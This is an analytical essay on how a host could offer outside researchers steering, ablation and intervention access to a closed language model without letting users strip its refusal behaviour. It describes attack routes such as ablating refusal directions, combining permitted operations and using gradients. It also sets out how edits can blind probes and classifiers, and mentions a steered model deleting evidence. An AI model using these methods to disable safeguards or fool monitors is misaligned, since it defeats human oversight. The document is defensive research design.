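An attacker could use the test as a guide. If the host reports that a vector caused 12 harmful answers, the attacker can adjust it and see whether the number falls below the limit. The attacker might eventually find a vector that passes the test but still causes harmful answers to other requests. The host could make this harder by keeping the test requests secret, changing some of them regularly, reporting only a pass or fail, and limiting the number of submissions. Honest researchers would then get less explanation when the host rejects a vector, so a person should be able to review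 disputed cases.

### Ablating a user's own direction

Users can ablate a direction to test whether the model depends on the information along it, which they often can't test by steering. In the example about choosing between "is" and "are", even a strong negative push would have left the differences between singular and plural subjects intact.

Letting users ablate a direction they supply is probably riskier than letting them add a vector, even though both can weaken refusal. An attacker who adds a vector must find a strength that defeats refusal without making the model incoherent. Ablation has no strength to tune, because it removes the activation's entire component along the direction. In Arditi and colleagues' study, ablation also left the models about as capable as before.

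For the same reason, a strength cap has nothing to limit in ordinary ablation. The host could offer a partial version instead:

h' = h − β(h·u)u

Setting β = 1 gives full ablation, while β = 0.5 halves the reading, for example from 3 to 1.5. With only partial ablation, researchers could still see whether a behaviour weakens as β increases, but would have weaker evidence about whether the model can do without the direction entirely. How well refusal survives partial ablation would have to be measured for each model.

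The host might also adjust the user's direction so that ablating it doesn't change the activation's component along a known refusal direction. Suppose the user's direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction is r = (1, 0) and the activation is h = (3, 4). Since h·u = 5 and 5u = (3, 4), ablating u removes the whole activation, including its component of 3 along r. If the host first removes u's overlap with r and rescales the result to length one, the direction becomes (0, 1). Ablating that direction gives (3, 0), so the component along r is still 3.

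This adjustment would protect against accidents better than against deliberate attacks, since a user could ablate a component of refusal that the host had not protected. It can also defeat the purpose of the research, because if a concept overlaps with refusal, as "danger" might, the adjusted edit no longer tests whether the model uses that concept.

The host could also limit the text that users can process with an ablated model. An edit that removes refusal does little harm if the model receives no harmful requests. For example, the experiment on verb agreement needs sentences about keys and cabinets, and the host could approve a dataset of them before allowing the ablation. This works for narrow experiments with a fixed design, but not for open-ended conversations or tests of refusal.

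### Submitting general intervention programs

Researchers developing new methods may not know in advance which operations they will need. NNsight, a programming tool, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a hosted service developed at Northeastern University, give them the widest access of any service described here. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a few lines of code set three neurons to a fixed value, which made Llama-3.1 8B produce "lie" instead of "truth". Users can also copy activations between runs, change how attention works, compute gradients, and update weights in a training loop.

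NNsight converts the user's code into an intervention graph, a record of each operation and of the model values it reads or replaces. It sends the graph to NDIF's servers, which carry out those operations while the model runs and return the values the user asked to save. The user doesn't have to load the model, which may be too large for a university's own computers.

Users need authorisation from a model's provider, which NDIF checks through Hugging Face, a website that distributes models. Several people can share one running model because their edits don't permanently change it. A program that alters weights works on a copy of them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this "safe co-tenancy", meaning that one user's experiment cannot disrupt another's, but it does not stop a user from removing the model's refusal behaviour. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that the tools could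 help people exploit models and urge users to deploy and monitor them responsibly.

NDIF was still running in April 2026. Its *Get Started* offers free access keys and lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, all open for public use. *The Fabric* says that the publicly funded computers are for educational and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator, and that anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. The service also has a browser version for people who do not want to write code. Wide access is easier to justify for these models because people can make the same edits to their own copies.

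Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage closed developers to adopt the same approach and argue, plausibly, that it can keep a model's weights secret. But if a closed model accepted every intervention graph, users could ablate refusal without stealing the weights, as easily as they can in an open-weight model.

A host can inspect an intervention graph because it consists of known operations. Anthropic's internal research system, Garçon, instead runs whatever code a researcher submits, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model for safety. With a graph, the host could reject any request that computes gradients or updates weights. Gradients deserve particular caution because they show how to change an activation to make a chosen output more likely, which lets an attacker find effective edits much faster than by trial and error.

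Checking the list of operations would not reveal what a program is for. Ablation requires only multiplication, addition and subtraction, which almost every legitimate experiment also uses. A host that lets users do arithmetic on activations and write the result back therefore permits ablation, whatever the operations are called.

A more restrictive design would replace general programs with templates. A template might copy activations from one approved text into another, or ablate a direction and compare the result with random controls. The host could test each template, set limits on its use, and add new templates as researchers request them. Researchers would lose some freedom and have to wait for new methods, but a small set of templates could cover many standard experiments. Researchers could still run general programs on open-weight models, and develop a method there before asking the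 host of a closed model to support it.

### Operations that are unsafe together

Users can combine even a few permitted operations to do things the host didn't intend. Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed this with ordinary commercial interfaces in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. One function returned log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of its top few tokens. Another, called logit bias, let users raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, for example to stop a model from using a word. Both had legitimate uses, and neither exposed much by itself. By using them together, users could bring other tokens into the visible top few and work out scores that the interface normally hid. From enough of these scores, the researchers recovered the size of some models' activations and, for some older models, the final matrix of weights in an equivalent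 form. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

That attack revealed part of a model without weakening its refusal, but a similar flaw in a research interface could allow safety bypass. Suppose a host allows users to read activations and add vectors but forbids ablation. For an activation h = (3, 4) and a direction u = (1, 0), a user could read h·u = 3, then add −3u to get (0, 4), the same result as ablation. The host could make this harder by requiring users to add the same vector at every token, because the amount that ablation removes varies between activations.

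Read access makes write access more dangerous in other ways. A user who can only add vectors has to judge each attempt by the model's output, but one who can also read activations can see how an edit changed the later layers, even when the model still refuses, and use that to choose the next edit. Raw activations would also help in an attack like Carlini and colleagues', because a user with both the final activations and the resulting scores can more easily work out the matrix between them.

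Giving read and edit access to separate projects would avoid some of this. But much interpretability research consists of finding a direction and then testing what it does, so the same researcher often needs both. A host could store the direction on its own server and let the researcher refer to it by name. The researcher could then test the direction without being able to download it, combine it with others or use it elsewhere. This would make the direction's geometry harder to study, but it would be adequate for many tests of cause and effect.

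The host also needs to review old permissions whenever it adds a new operation. A function that returns raw activations might have been safe when users could steer only with vectors from the catalogue, but become unsafe once they can submit their own. Testing all of a user's permissions together would catch problems that separate reviews miss.

When several developers share an interface, users may be able to combine operations offered on different models. One developer might allow raw reading while another allows custom vectors, and two accounts might divide up an attack that neither could carry out within its own limits. Quotas and records would therefore have to cover a person's activity on the whole interface, along with any related accounts the operator can identify. Developers might reasonably object to sharing details of research on an unreleased model, so the operator would need to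 compare these records without showing each developer what users did with another's model.

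## Safeguards that still work when the model is edited

Some edits that weaken refusal will probably get past any limits on operations, so a host needs safeguards that keep working after refusal fails. Whether a safeguard keeps working depends largely on whether it uses activations that the user can change.

### What each safeguard depends on

A model's refusals depend entirely on activations that the user can edit, but an output classifier that runs as a separate model, like the output filter on Goodfire's Ember, reads only text. Edits can still affect the classifier indirectly, because steered text may be repetitive, switch languages or follow an odd format, and a classifier trained on ordinary answers may be worse at recognising harm in it.

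A classifier that checks only the prompt also does not depend on the activations, but it cannot detect harm caused by the edit. If a user sends an innocent programming request and turns up a feature for malicious code, the prompt will pass, and only a check on the output could catch any malicious code the model writes.

An activation probe takes its input from the model that the user is editing. The simplest kind multiplies the activation h by a list of learned weights w and adds a constant b. Steering with αv changes its score to

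w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

The last term depends on the vector and its strength, not on whether the text is harmful. It can lower the score of a dangerous answer, or raise the score of a sentence about keys and cabinets enough that the host blocks a harmless experiment.

How an edit affects a probe depends on which layers the probe reads. A model computes its layers in order, so an edit cannot change what earlier layers compute for the same token, but it does carry through to later ones. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, briefly added a vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B while feeding the model fixed text, and found systematic changes in the features active in later layers. Because the text was fixed, different wording could not have caused these changes. A probe that reads only layers before the edit avoids this problem but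 misses whatever information the later layers add.

The host could instead run the probe on an unedited copy of the model as it reads the prompt and the finished answer. The user's edit could then affect the probe only by changing the answer's text, as with a separate classifier. This takes extra computing time, but less than generating the answer, because a model can process existing text many tokens at a time.

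### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic trains its main filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on synthetic examples based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that attackers got past this version by eliciting answers that looked harmless without the prompt. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing.

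Running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the version designed for production starts with a probe. The probe reads activations from every layer of the main model and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The whole system would have blocked 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version.

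Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack each design. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
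| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The newest design had the best results, but the vulnerability counts are small. If it were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. This estimate assumes that attempts were independent, but attackers learn as they go. The rewards and the models also varied between tests. It is safer to conclude that all four systems were hard to break, and that nobody in the programme found an attack on the newest one that worked on all eight questions.

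These results are less reassuring for an edited model, because the production system depends on activations in two ways. The separate classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe passes on, and the final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. An edit that disturbs the probe could therefore undermine the classifier without changing it directly.

A research host could fix this by sending every exchange to the separate classifier and using only its score. This would take more computing than Anthropic's production system, which needs about a fortieth as much as the original exchange classifier. That saving matters a great deal for a product with millions of users, but a research interface would have far less traffic and should be able to do without it. The host would lose some accuracy, since Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier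 make different mistakes and work better together. Running a probe on an unedited copy of the model could recover that benefit.

The attacks also had to defeat the main model's own refusals. A user who had ablated refusal would have to defeat only the classifiers, and the published rates don't show how well the classifiers perform alone. Cunningham and colleagues do cite earlier work suggesting that the classifiers provide most of the protection.

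Anthropic used a similar arrangement to guard against hacking when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model reserved for selected partners, but comes with extra safeguards. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate classifier helps decide whether to block exchanges the probe flags.

These safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on a test in which models try to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Flagging took an average of 27 turns, so a user might have received useful partial work before the block. An automated attacker that could restart whenever it was blocked still completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% against Claude Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. AISI needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single hacking questions. After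 about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one.

In one public competition, people attacked a version of Opus 4.8 protected by safeguards much like Fable 5's. Anthropic had to train a new probe on Opus 4.8's activations, though it used the same training data as for Fable 5's probe. Because a probe is fitted to a particular model, there is some reason to doubt that it would work on a heavily edited version of that model.

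### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to deploy probes against hacking requests. The paper's probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the prompt, and do not check the answer. If an edit made the model produce harmful output from an innocent prompt, such a probe would have nothing harmful to detect.

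They compared their chosen probe with a more expensive method, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the prompt. The table gives the share of attacks that each missed.

| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that develop over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
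| Requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks. Overall, it performed about as well as the language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for clear cases and the language model for the uncertain 8% or so gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the difference was within measurement uncertainty.

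A probe can become much less accurate when conditions change. One older type missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, because it averaged its score over many harmless tokens. Kramár and colleagues solved that problem with better designs that did not need long prompts in training. Editing activations changes a probe's input in a different way, so good results on long prompts do not show that a probe will work on edited activations. A host could include activations from steered runs in the training data, then test the probe on steering vectors that were not used in training.

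The attackers in all the tests described here used prompts, conversations and software tools, without editing the model's activations. These were the right tests for a public product, but a host would need to repeat the measurements with the edits its users could make before relying on the same filters in a research interface.

### How much gets through

The share of harmful requests that ends in a delivered harmful answer depends on two rates:

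delivered = a × m

Here a is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and m is the share of those answers that the classifier misses. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Model answers | Classifier misses | User receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Refusal weakened by an edit | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| The same edit, with unusual wording | 80% | 20% | 16% |
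| The same edit, with a probe that passes on only 60% of harmful answers | 80% | 43% | 34.4% |

In the second row, the classifier works as well as before, blocking 76 of the 80 harmful answers per 100 requests, but users receive 40 times as many harmful answers because the model produces 40 times as many. In the last row, the classifier receives only 60% of the harmful answers and catches 95% of those, so it stops 57% of all harmful answers and misses 43%.

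The value of m has to come from tests on answers that the edited model wrote. It could be lower than the rate for jailbreaks, because a model without refusal will answer a plain request in plain language, which is probably the easiest kind of answer for a classifier to catch. People who use jailbreaks often disguise a request to get past both refusal and the filters, and the disguise makes the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A user of the edited model can also disguise a request to get past the classifier, and the edit may leave more of the model's ability intact than a complicated jailbreak would.

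The host can also treat blocked answers as a warning. In the second row, the classifier blocks 19 harmful answers for every one it misses, so a host that suspends an account after three blocks would usually stop the user before the first harmful answer gets through. In the third row the ratio falls to four to one, and the same rule would give much less protection. Innocent experiments will also cause some blocks, and someone has to review those blocks quickly so researchers can keep working.

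The acceptable rate should depend on the subject, as should the threshold for vectors in a catalogue. For the most dangerous subjects, the host could give researchers only measurements and no text.

### Training the model to resist edits

Developers can also train the model so that edits have less effect on refusal. Ordinary adversarial training shows a model prompts that get past its refusals and trains it to refuse them. Latent adversarial training does the same with changes to activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version that alternates between finding changes that get past the model's refusals and training the model to refuse despite them.

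Let f(x) be the activations for a harmful prompt x, and let g be the rest of the model, which turns activations into an answer. The training program first looks for a change δ, no longer than a limit ε, that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible:

minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer), with |δ| ≤ ε

L is the loss, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. The program then keeps δ in place and adjusts the model's weights so that it refuses anyway:

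minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal)

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary conversations, or penalised changes in its behaviour on them, to keep it from learning to refuse everything. They applied the perturbation δ at several layers, but only to the prompt's tokens.

The most effective of six kinds of attack tested on Llama-3 8B succeeded 49% of the time against the original model, 14% after ordinary refusal training, and 7% after combined training that included latent adversarial training. The other five succeeded 0% to 3% of the time after the combined training. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 64% to 61%, and it still answered nearly all harmless requests.

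The combination also included adversarial training on the model's input, and Sheshadri and colleagues had no Llama-3 run without the latent part, so it is unclear how much that part contributed. They also found new jailbreaks by hand. More importantly for a research interface, all six attacks worked through text, so these results do not measure how much the training helps against steering. It plausibly does help, because it directly opposes changes to activations.

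If the developer trains the model against changes up to length ε, the host could cap users' edits at that length and restrict them to the same layers. The model would then have been trained against edits of about the size that users can make. This would not guarantee that refusal survives, because training finds only some of the harmful changes within the limit, and users might edit activations at the answer's tokens as well as the prompt's. Full ablation would need a separate test, since the amount it removes varies from one activation to the next.

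Kramár and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of relying on any kind of refusal training. They write that current methods are not robust enough, and give this as their reason for monitoring requests instead. Even if latent adversarial training improves refusal substantially, a host would still need an output classifier.

Such training also changes the model being studied. If a developer hardened only the hosted copy, the results of an experiment on how easily refusal fails would apply to that copy, not to the product. A model trained to resist changes to its activations may also respond less to harmless steering. A researcher who saw no effect could not tell whether the direction was unimportant to the original model or the training had made the copy insensitive.

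Hardening only the copy that outsiders study could also mislead auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same method to remove backdoors without knowing what triggered them, so an auditor looking for hidden behaviour in a hardened copy might find none even though the deployed model still had it. A developer could avoid these problems by deploying the hardened model too, so that outsiders study the version people use.

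### Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data

A model cannot reveal facts it never learned, so developers can remove documents on selected dangerous subjects before training starts. O'Brien and colleagues studied this approach in 2025. If a user then ablates refusal, the model may answer a request to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous but lack the details to do it well.

Unlike the other safeguards, filtering limits what a user gains by removing refusal, though it does not make refusal harder to remove. Its protection also does not depend on activations, because adding a vector can bring out knowledge in the weights but is very unlikely to supply a laboratory procedure that the weights don't contain.

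The alternative is to train the model first and remove the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. This is much cheaper, but Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training often suppresses an ability without removing it. Someone who can edit activations might be able to restore a suppressed ability. Sheshadri and colleagues found that adding latent adversarial training made unlearned knowledge harder to teach back. This result is encouraging, but it does not show whether the knowledge would stay suppressed under steering.

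Filtering should work best when the danger comes from specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents, as with some biological and chemical weapons. It is poorly suited to fraud, which needs no rare knowledge, and to hacking. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful hacking requests closely resemble useful security questions and ordinary programming. A developer that removed everything an attacker might use would also remove much of what the model needs to write and fix code well. Nor can filtering stop a user from pasting a technical paper into the prompt and asking the model to reason from it.

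For a research interface, the main drawback of filtering is that the developer cannot apply it to a finished model. The developer would have to train a second frontier model just for outside researchers, which would be extremely expensive. That model would also have different weights and possibly different directions for the same concepts. Outsiders could use it to study grammar or develop methods, but not to check claims about the deployed model's internals or measure how much the deployed model knows about biological weapons.

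Safeguards outside the model interfere less with research. An output classifier, for example, can block an answer without changing any of the activations that researchers want to study.

### Steering as a safeguard

Developers may also want to use steering themselves. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it wrote in the system card that some safeguards would make the model less effective without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which gave three examples: changing the prompt, steering vectors, and a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small part of a model. The safeguards applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as designing the systems used to train them. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

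Researchers objected that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised to make the safeguards visible. The revised system card, dated 11 June, no longer mentions steering vectors as a safeguard. It says only that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8.

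The report that Fable 5 used steering as a safeguard is therefore only partly confirmed. Anthropic named steering as a possible method, but neither version of the wording shows that a steering vector was ever applied to a user's request. Steering was never the stated protection against hacking or biological weapons. For those risks, Fable 5 openly switched to another model from the start.

Even so, the plan shows how a developer's steering could conflict with a researcher's. Suppose the developer adds a vector s to the activation and the user adds v:

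h' = h + s + v

If part of the user's vector v points in the opposite direction to the safeguard vector s, the user's edit cancels some of the safeguard. This could happen by accident in research on a related concept, and a user with enough freedom could do it on purpose. The host could apply s after the user's edit, but then the researcher would be measuring the effect of both vectors and might attribute it to v alone.

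The problem is worse if the safeguard is hidden and applies only to certain topics. A researcher might compare activations for texts about training language models with activations for texts about cooking. If the host adds s only to the first group, the difference between the groups will include s. The researcher could then publish a direction for "machine learning" that is partly the developer's steering vector. Side effects could also distort the results. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the Fable 5 safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures.

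A research interface should therefore leave such safeguards off while users edit activations, and rely on a separate output classifier for the same topics. If the developer keeps them on, the host could record each run in which they were active and tell the researcher to exclude it. Switching to another model partway through an experiment would be no better than hidden steering, so a blocked run should stop with a notice that explains why.

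## Returning measurements instead of model text

A user who ablates refusal can benefit from a harmful answer only if some usable part of it leaves the host's servers. Besides filtering answers with an output classifier, the host can run the experiment itself and return only a measurement, such as the share of requests the model refused. That may be all the researcher needs. In the verb-agreement experiment, for example, the result was how often the model produced "are", so nobody had to read the sentences.

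### Four kinds of result

Suppose a researcher steers a model and sends it 500 harmful requests. The host could return the full text of every answer, only the text that passes an output classifier, a score for each answer, or one figure for the whole set.

With full text, the researcher can check every verdict and notice things nobody planned to measure, but a misuser also gets everything the edited model writes. Filtered text is a reasonable compromise for ordinary subjects. It works poorly for research on refusal, because the classifier removes the answers being studied, and a misuser still gets whatever the classifier misses.

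With a score for each answer, a researcher can see whether an edit affects requests about fraud more than requests about weapons, or whether the same requests fail at every edit strength. An attacker can use the same scores to learn which combinations of edit and request work. Returning only an aggregate, such as "the model answered 14% of the requests", keeps this detail from both of them.

The same researcher could receive full text for sentences about keys and cabinets and only aggregates for requests about pathogens.

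### Letting the developer run the analysis

Shevlane proposed that researchers upload their analysis to the developer, who would run it and return only the results, so that the model's design stays private. The same arrangement can also keep harmful text from getting out if the results are narrow enough. Shevlane also mentioned a looser alternative, in which trusted researchers get deeper access and agree not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model.

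*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of software from the nonprofit OpenMined that works in much this way. In the first, researchers studied whether the video platform Dailymotion's recommendations favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion gave them mock data to write their code with, reviewed the code, and ran it on the real data. The researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos, and they never saw the real data. Users of a research interface could write their code with an open-weight model instead of mock data.

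In the second trial, AISI wanted to keep its biology questions private, and Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights. They placed the questions and weights in a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment, which issued certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours, but it used public questions and GPT-2, an old, small, public model. Beers and Toner expect the largest models to need significant engineering work. Neither trial involved editing activations.

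When the developer runs the analysis, the researcher has to trust the developer. In OpenMined's trials, the owner could refuse any question, so a company could turn down a study that might embarrass it. Beers and Toner suggest laws that would require companies to cooperate with important research. A dishonest developer could also accept the study and report false results.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated that kind of cheating. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and had an auditor look for cases where the developer had reported a classifier's response to a different input. Access to the classifier's internal layers was decisive. When the auditor instead estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries and a larger analysis tool helped more than deeper access. These classifiers are tiny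 compared with language models, so the numbers may not carry over. Still, the results suggest that without seeing inside a model, a researcher can estimate an average well but may struggle to tell whether the reported responses are genuine, which certificates from an enclave would help establish.

Some questions about text need judgement, such as whether a steered model's output ever mentions that it was being tested. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting a language model inside the enclave to read the private material, answer true-or-false questions about it, and sign the answers. The signature would show where an answer came from, but the answer could still be wrong.

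### Anthropic's pilot with usage data

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Each group chose its own questions and received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations, but never the raw chats. The groups had no access to Claude's activations, so the pilot is evidence about returning measurements but not about the safety of steering.

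The tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), has Claude answer the researchers' questions about each conversation. It groups similar answers into clusters, drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and has Claude describe the rest. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Each group submitted a proposal with its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them into a form the tool could use.
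2. Anthropic ran the questions on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, so that the researchers could compare the results with the original text and revise their questions.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.
4. Anthropic ran the analysis on Claude conversations.
5. Staff read every cluster description and removed or redacted some before sharing the results.
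6. The researchers had about 60 days to write up their findings, and Anthropic checked the drafts for accuracy.

The agreements limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company.

The fifth step is the most relevant to safety bypass. Anthropic shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. It removed or redacted 1.8–3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each group, covering 3.0–4.3% of the conversations. Aggregate descriptions written as text can therefore reveal a bypass method, a problem that a host avoids by returning only numbers.

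A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute in *CLIOPATRA* that this audit is conclusive. On a local copy of the tool, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against the real system, partly because it does not publish the sampling dates until a study is over. The dispute is about users' private information, which an experiment on a fixed list of test requests doesn't contain, but it is a reason to doubt that combining several informal safeguards guarantees protection.

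The pilot was also slow and expensive, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic discarded the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them. It warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. A host that used a model to look for odd behaviour in steered answers would therefore need to let the model reply "nothing notable".

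### Measuring refusal at five strengths

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a vector affects refusal. The host runs the model on 500 fixed harmful requests at five steering strengths, and a judge model marks each response as a refusal or an answer. The researcher receives this table, in which all the numbers are invented:

| Strength | Refusals out of 500 | Refusal rate | 95% confidence interval |
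|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 98% | 96.4–98.9% |
| 1 | 480 | 96% | 93.9–97.4% |
| 2 | 430 | 86% | 82.7–88.8% |
| 3 | 310 | 62% | 57.7–66.1% |
| 4 | 370 | 74% | 70.0–77.7% |

The intervals account for chance in which requests were on the list. If the judge is accurate, refusal clearly weakens between strengths 1 and 3, because those intervals are far apart. The host could run a control with random vectors and report it in the same format.

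The difference between strengths 0 and 1 is less clear. The model answered ten more requests at strength 1, but the intervals overlap. Because the requests were the same both times, the researcher can learn more from how many verdicts changed. If ten refusals became answers and no answers became refusals, chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided only about 0.2% of the time. If 20 refusals became answers and ten answers became refusals, the figure would be about 10%. Both cases give the same refusal rates, so the host should also return the number of changes in each direction.

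At strength 4, refusal seems to recover. The vector may stop working when it is too strong, or the model may be writing nonsense that the judge doesn't count as an answer. Cao and colleagues similarly found that their strongest steering left few coherent responses. Anyone who read a few transcripts would know which explanation is right. The host could add an "incoherent" category to the table, but only after someone anticipates the problem.

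The confidence intervals do not account for the judge's mistakes. *SARSteer* (2025), which used steering to make audio-language models refuse more reliably, had people check 500 of a judge's verdicts. The judge had labeled 43 safe responses unsafe and 3 unsafe responses safe. It therefore overcounted unsafe responses by a net 40, or 8 percentage points, four times the difference between strengths 0 and 1 in the example. In all 43 cases, the model had refused and then added related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention. An error that stayed the same at every strength would matter less for comparisons, but steering can change how a model words its refusals, which can change the error.

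*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed much worse. People rated 6,642 responses, mostly produced by jailbreaks, that one judge had flagged as harmful. The paper counts only 1,437 of them as harmful, or about 22%, although it prints 78% beside that number. Four other judges tested on these responses did only slightly better than chance on average. These results probably overstate how bad judges are in ordinary use, because the sample excluded everything the first judge had considered safe, including most of the plain refusals. But the judges' accuracy also depended on which model had written the response, and a steered model may write quite differently from the models used to validate a judge.

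The paper recommends multiplying the reported number of harmful answers by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. At strength 2, the judge in the example labeled 70 answers harmful. If the host's staff read a random 35 of them and agree that 21 are harmful, the precision is 60%. The corrected count is 70 × 0.6 = 42, and the refusal rate rises from 86% to 91.6%. This correction doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed, so staff would also have to read some of the responses it labeled as refusals.

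No correction will reveal behaviour that the scorer was not set up to detect. In Anthropic's experiment on test awareness, for example, a misbehaviour rate would not have shown that the steered model deleted evidence without discussing the decision. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that signs of an AI agent's intent often appear in its reasoning before it acts. It recommends recording the grader's input, scoring rules and decision. A host that returns only a rate could still keep these records so that someone can check them when a result looks odd.

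### A budget for leakage

A measurement still carries some information, and a determined user might try to get text out through it. If a result can take N different values, it carries at most log₂(N) bits. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values:

log₂(101) ≈ 6.66 bits

Suppose the host wants to keep a particular 3,000-bit passage from leaving. That is 375 characters of plain, uncompressed text, or a short paragraph. Since 3,000 ÷ 6.66 ≈ 450.6, a user would need at least 451 scores to extract it. The same calculation gives an upper limit for each way of reporting the experiment above, which produced 2,500 responses:

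| What the host returns | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| Full text, at 2,000 characters per response | 40 million bits |
| A score from 0 to 100 for each response | About 16,600 bits |
| "Refused" or "answered" for each response | 2,500 bits |
| One count for each strength | About 45 bits |

The confidence intervals add nothing, because anyone can calculate them from the counts.

With a fixed scorer, the actual leakage is usually far below the maximum. A refusal score depends on whether the model refused and reveals almost nothing about the chemistry in its answer. If users can write the scoring code, they decide what the scores mean and could make each one stand for a letter. The limit is also much higher if the code can return ordinary 64-bit numbers, since 47 of them can hold 3,000 bits. A single raw activation of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 131,072 bits, almost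 44 times the size of the passage. A host that accepts scoring code should review it, as Dailymotion did, and also restrict what the code can return, because a reviewer may overlook a disguised encoding.

Coarser scores leak less information, though they may also measure less well. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether a 0–100 scale has any advantage over a 0–10 scale. The 0–10 scale carries at most 3.5 bits per score, so it is a sensible default until someone shows that researchers need the longer one.

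Leakage adds up over repeated queries. Shevlane suggested query quotas to make models harder to copy. A host could instead set the quota in bits. With 3,000 bits for a project, a researcher could run the five-strength experiment 66 times if each run returned only the counts, but not even once if it returned a 0–100 score for every response.

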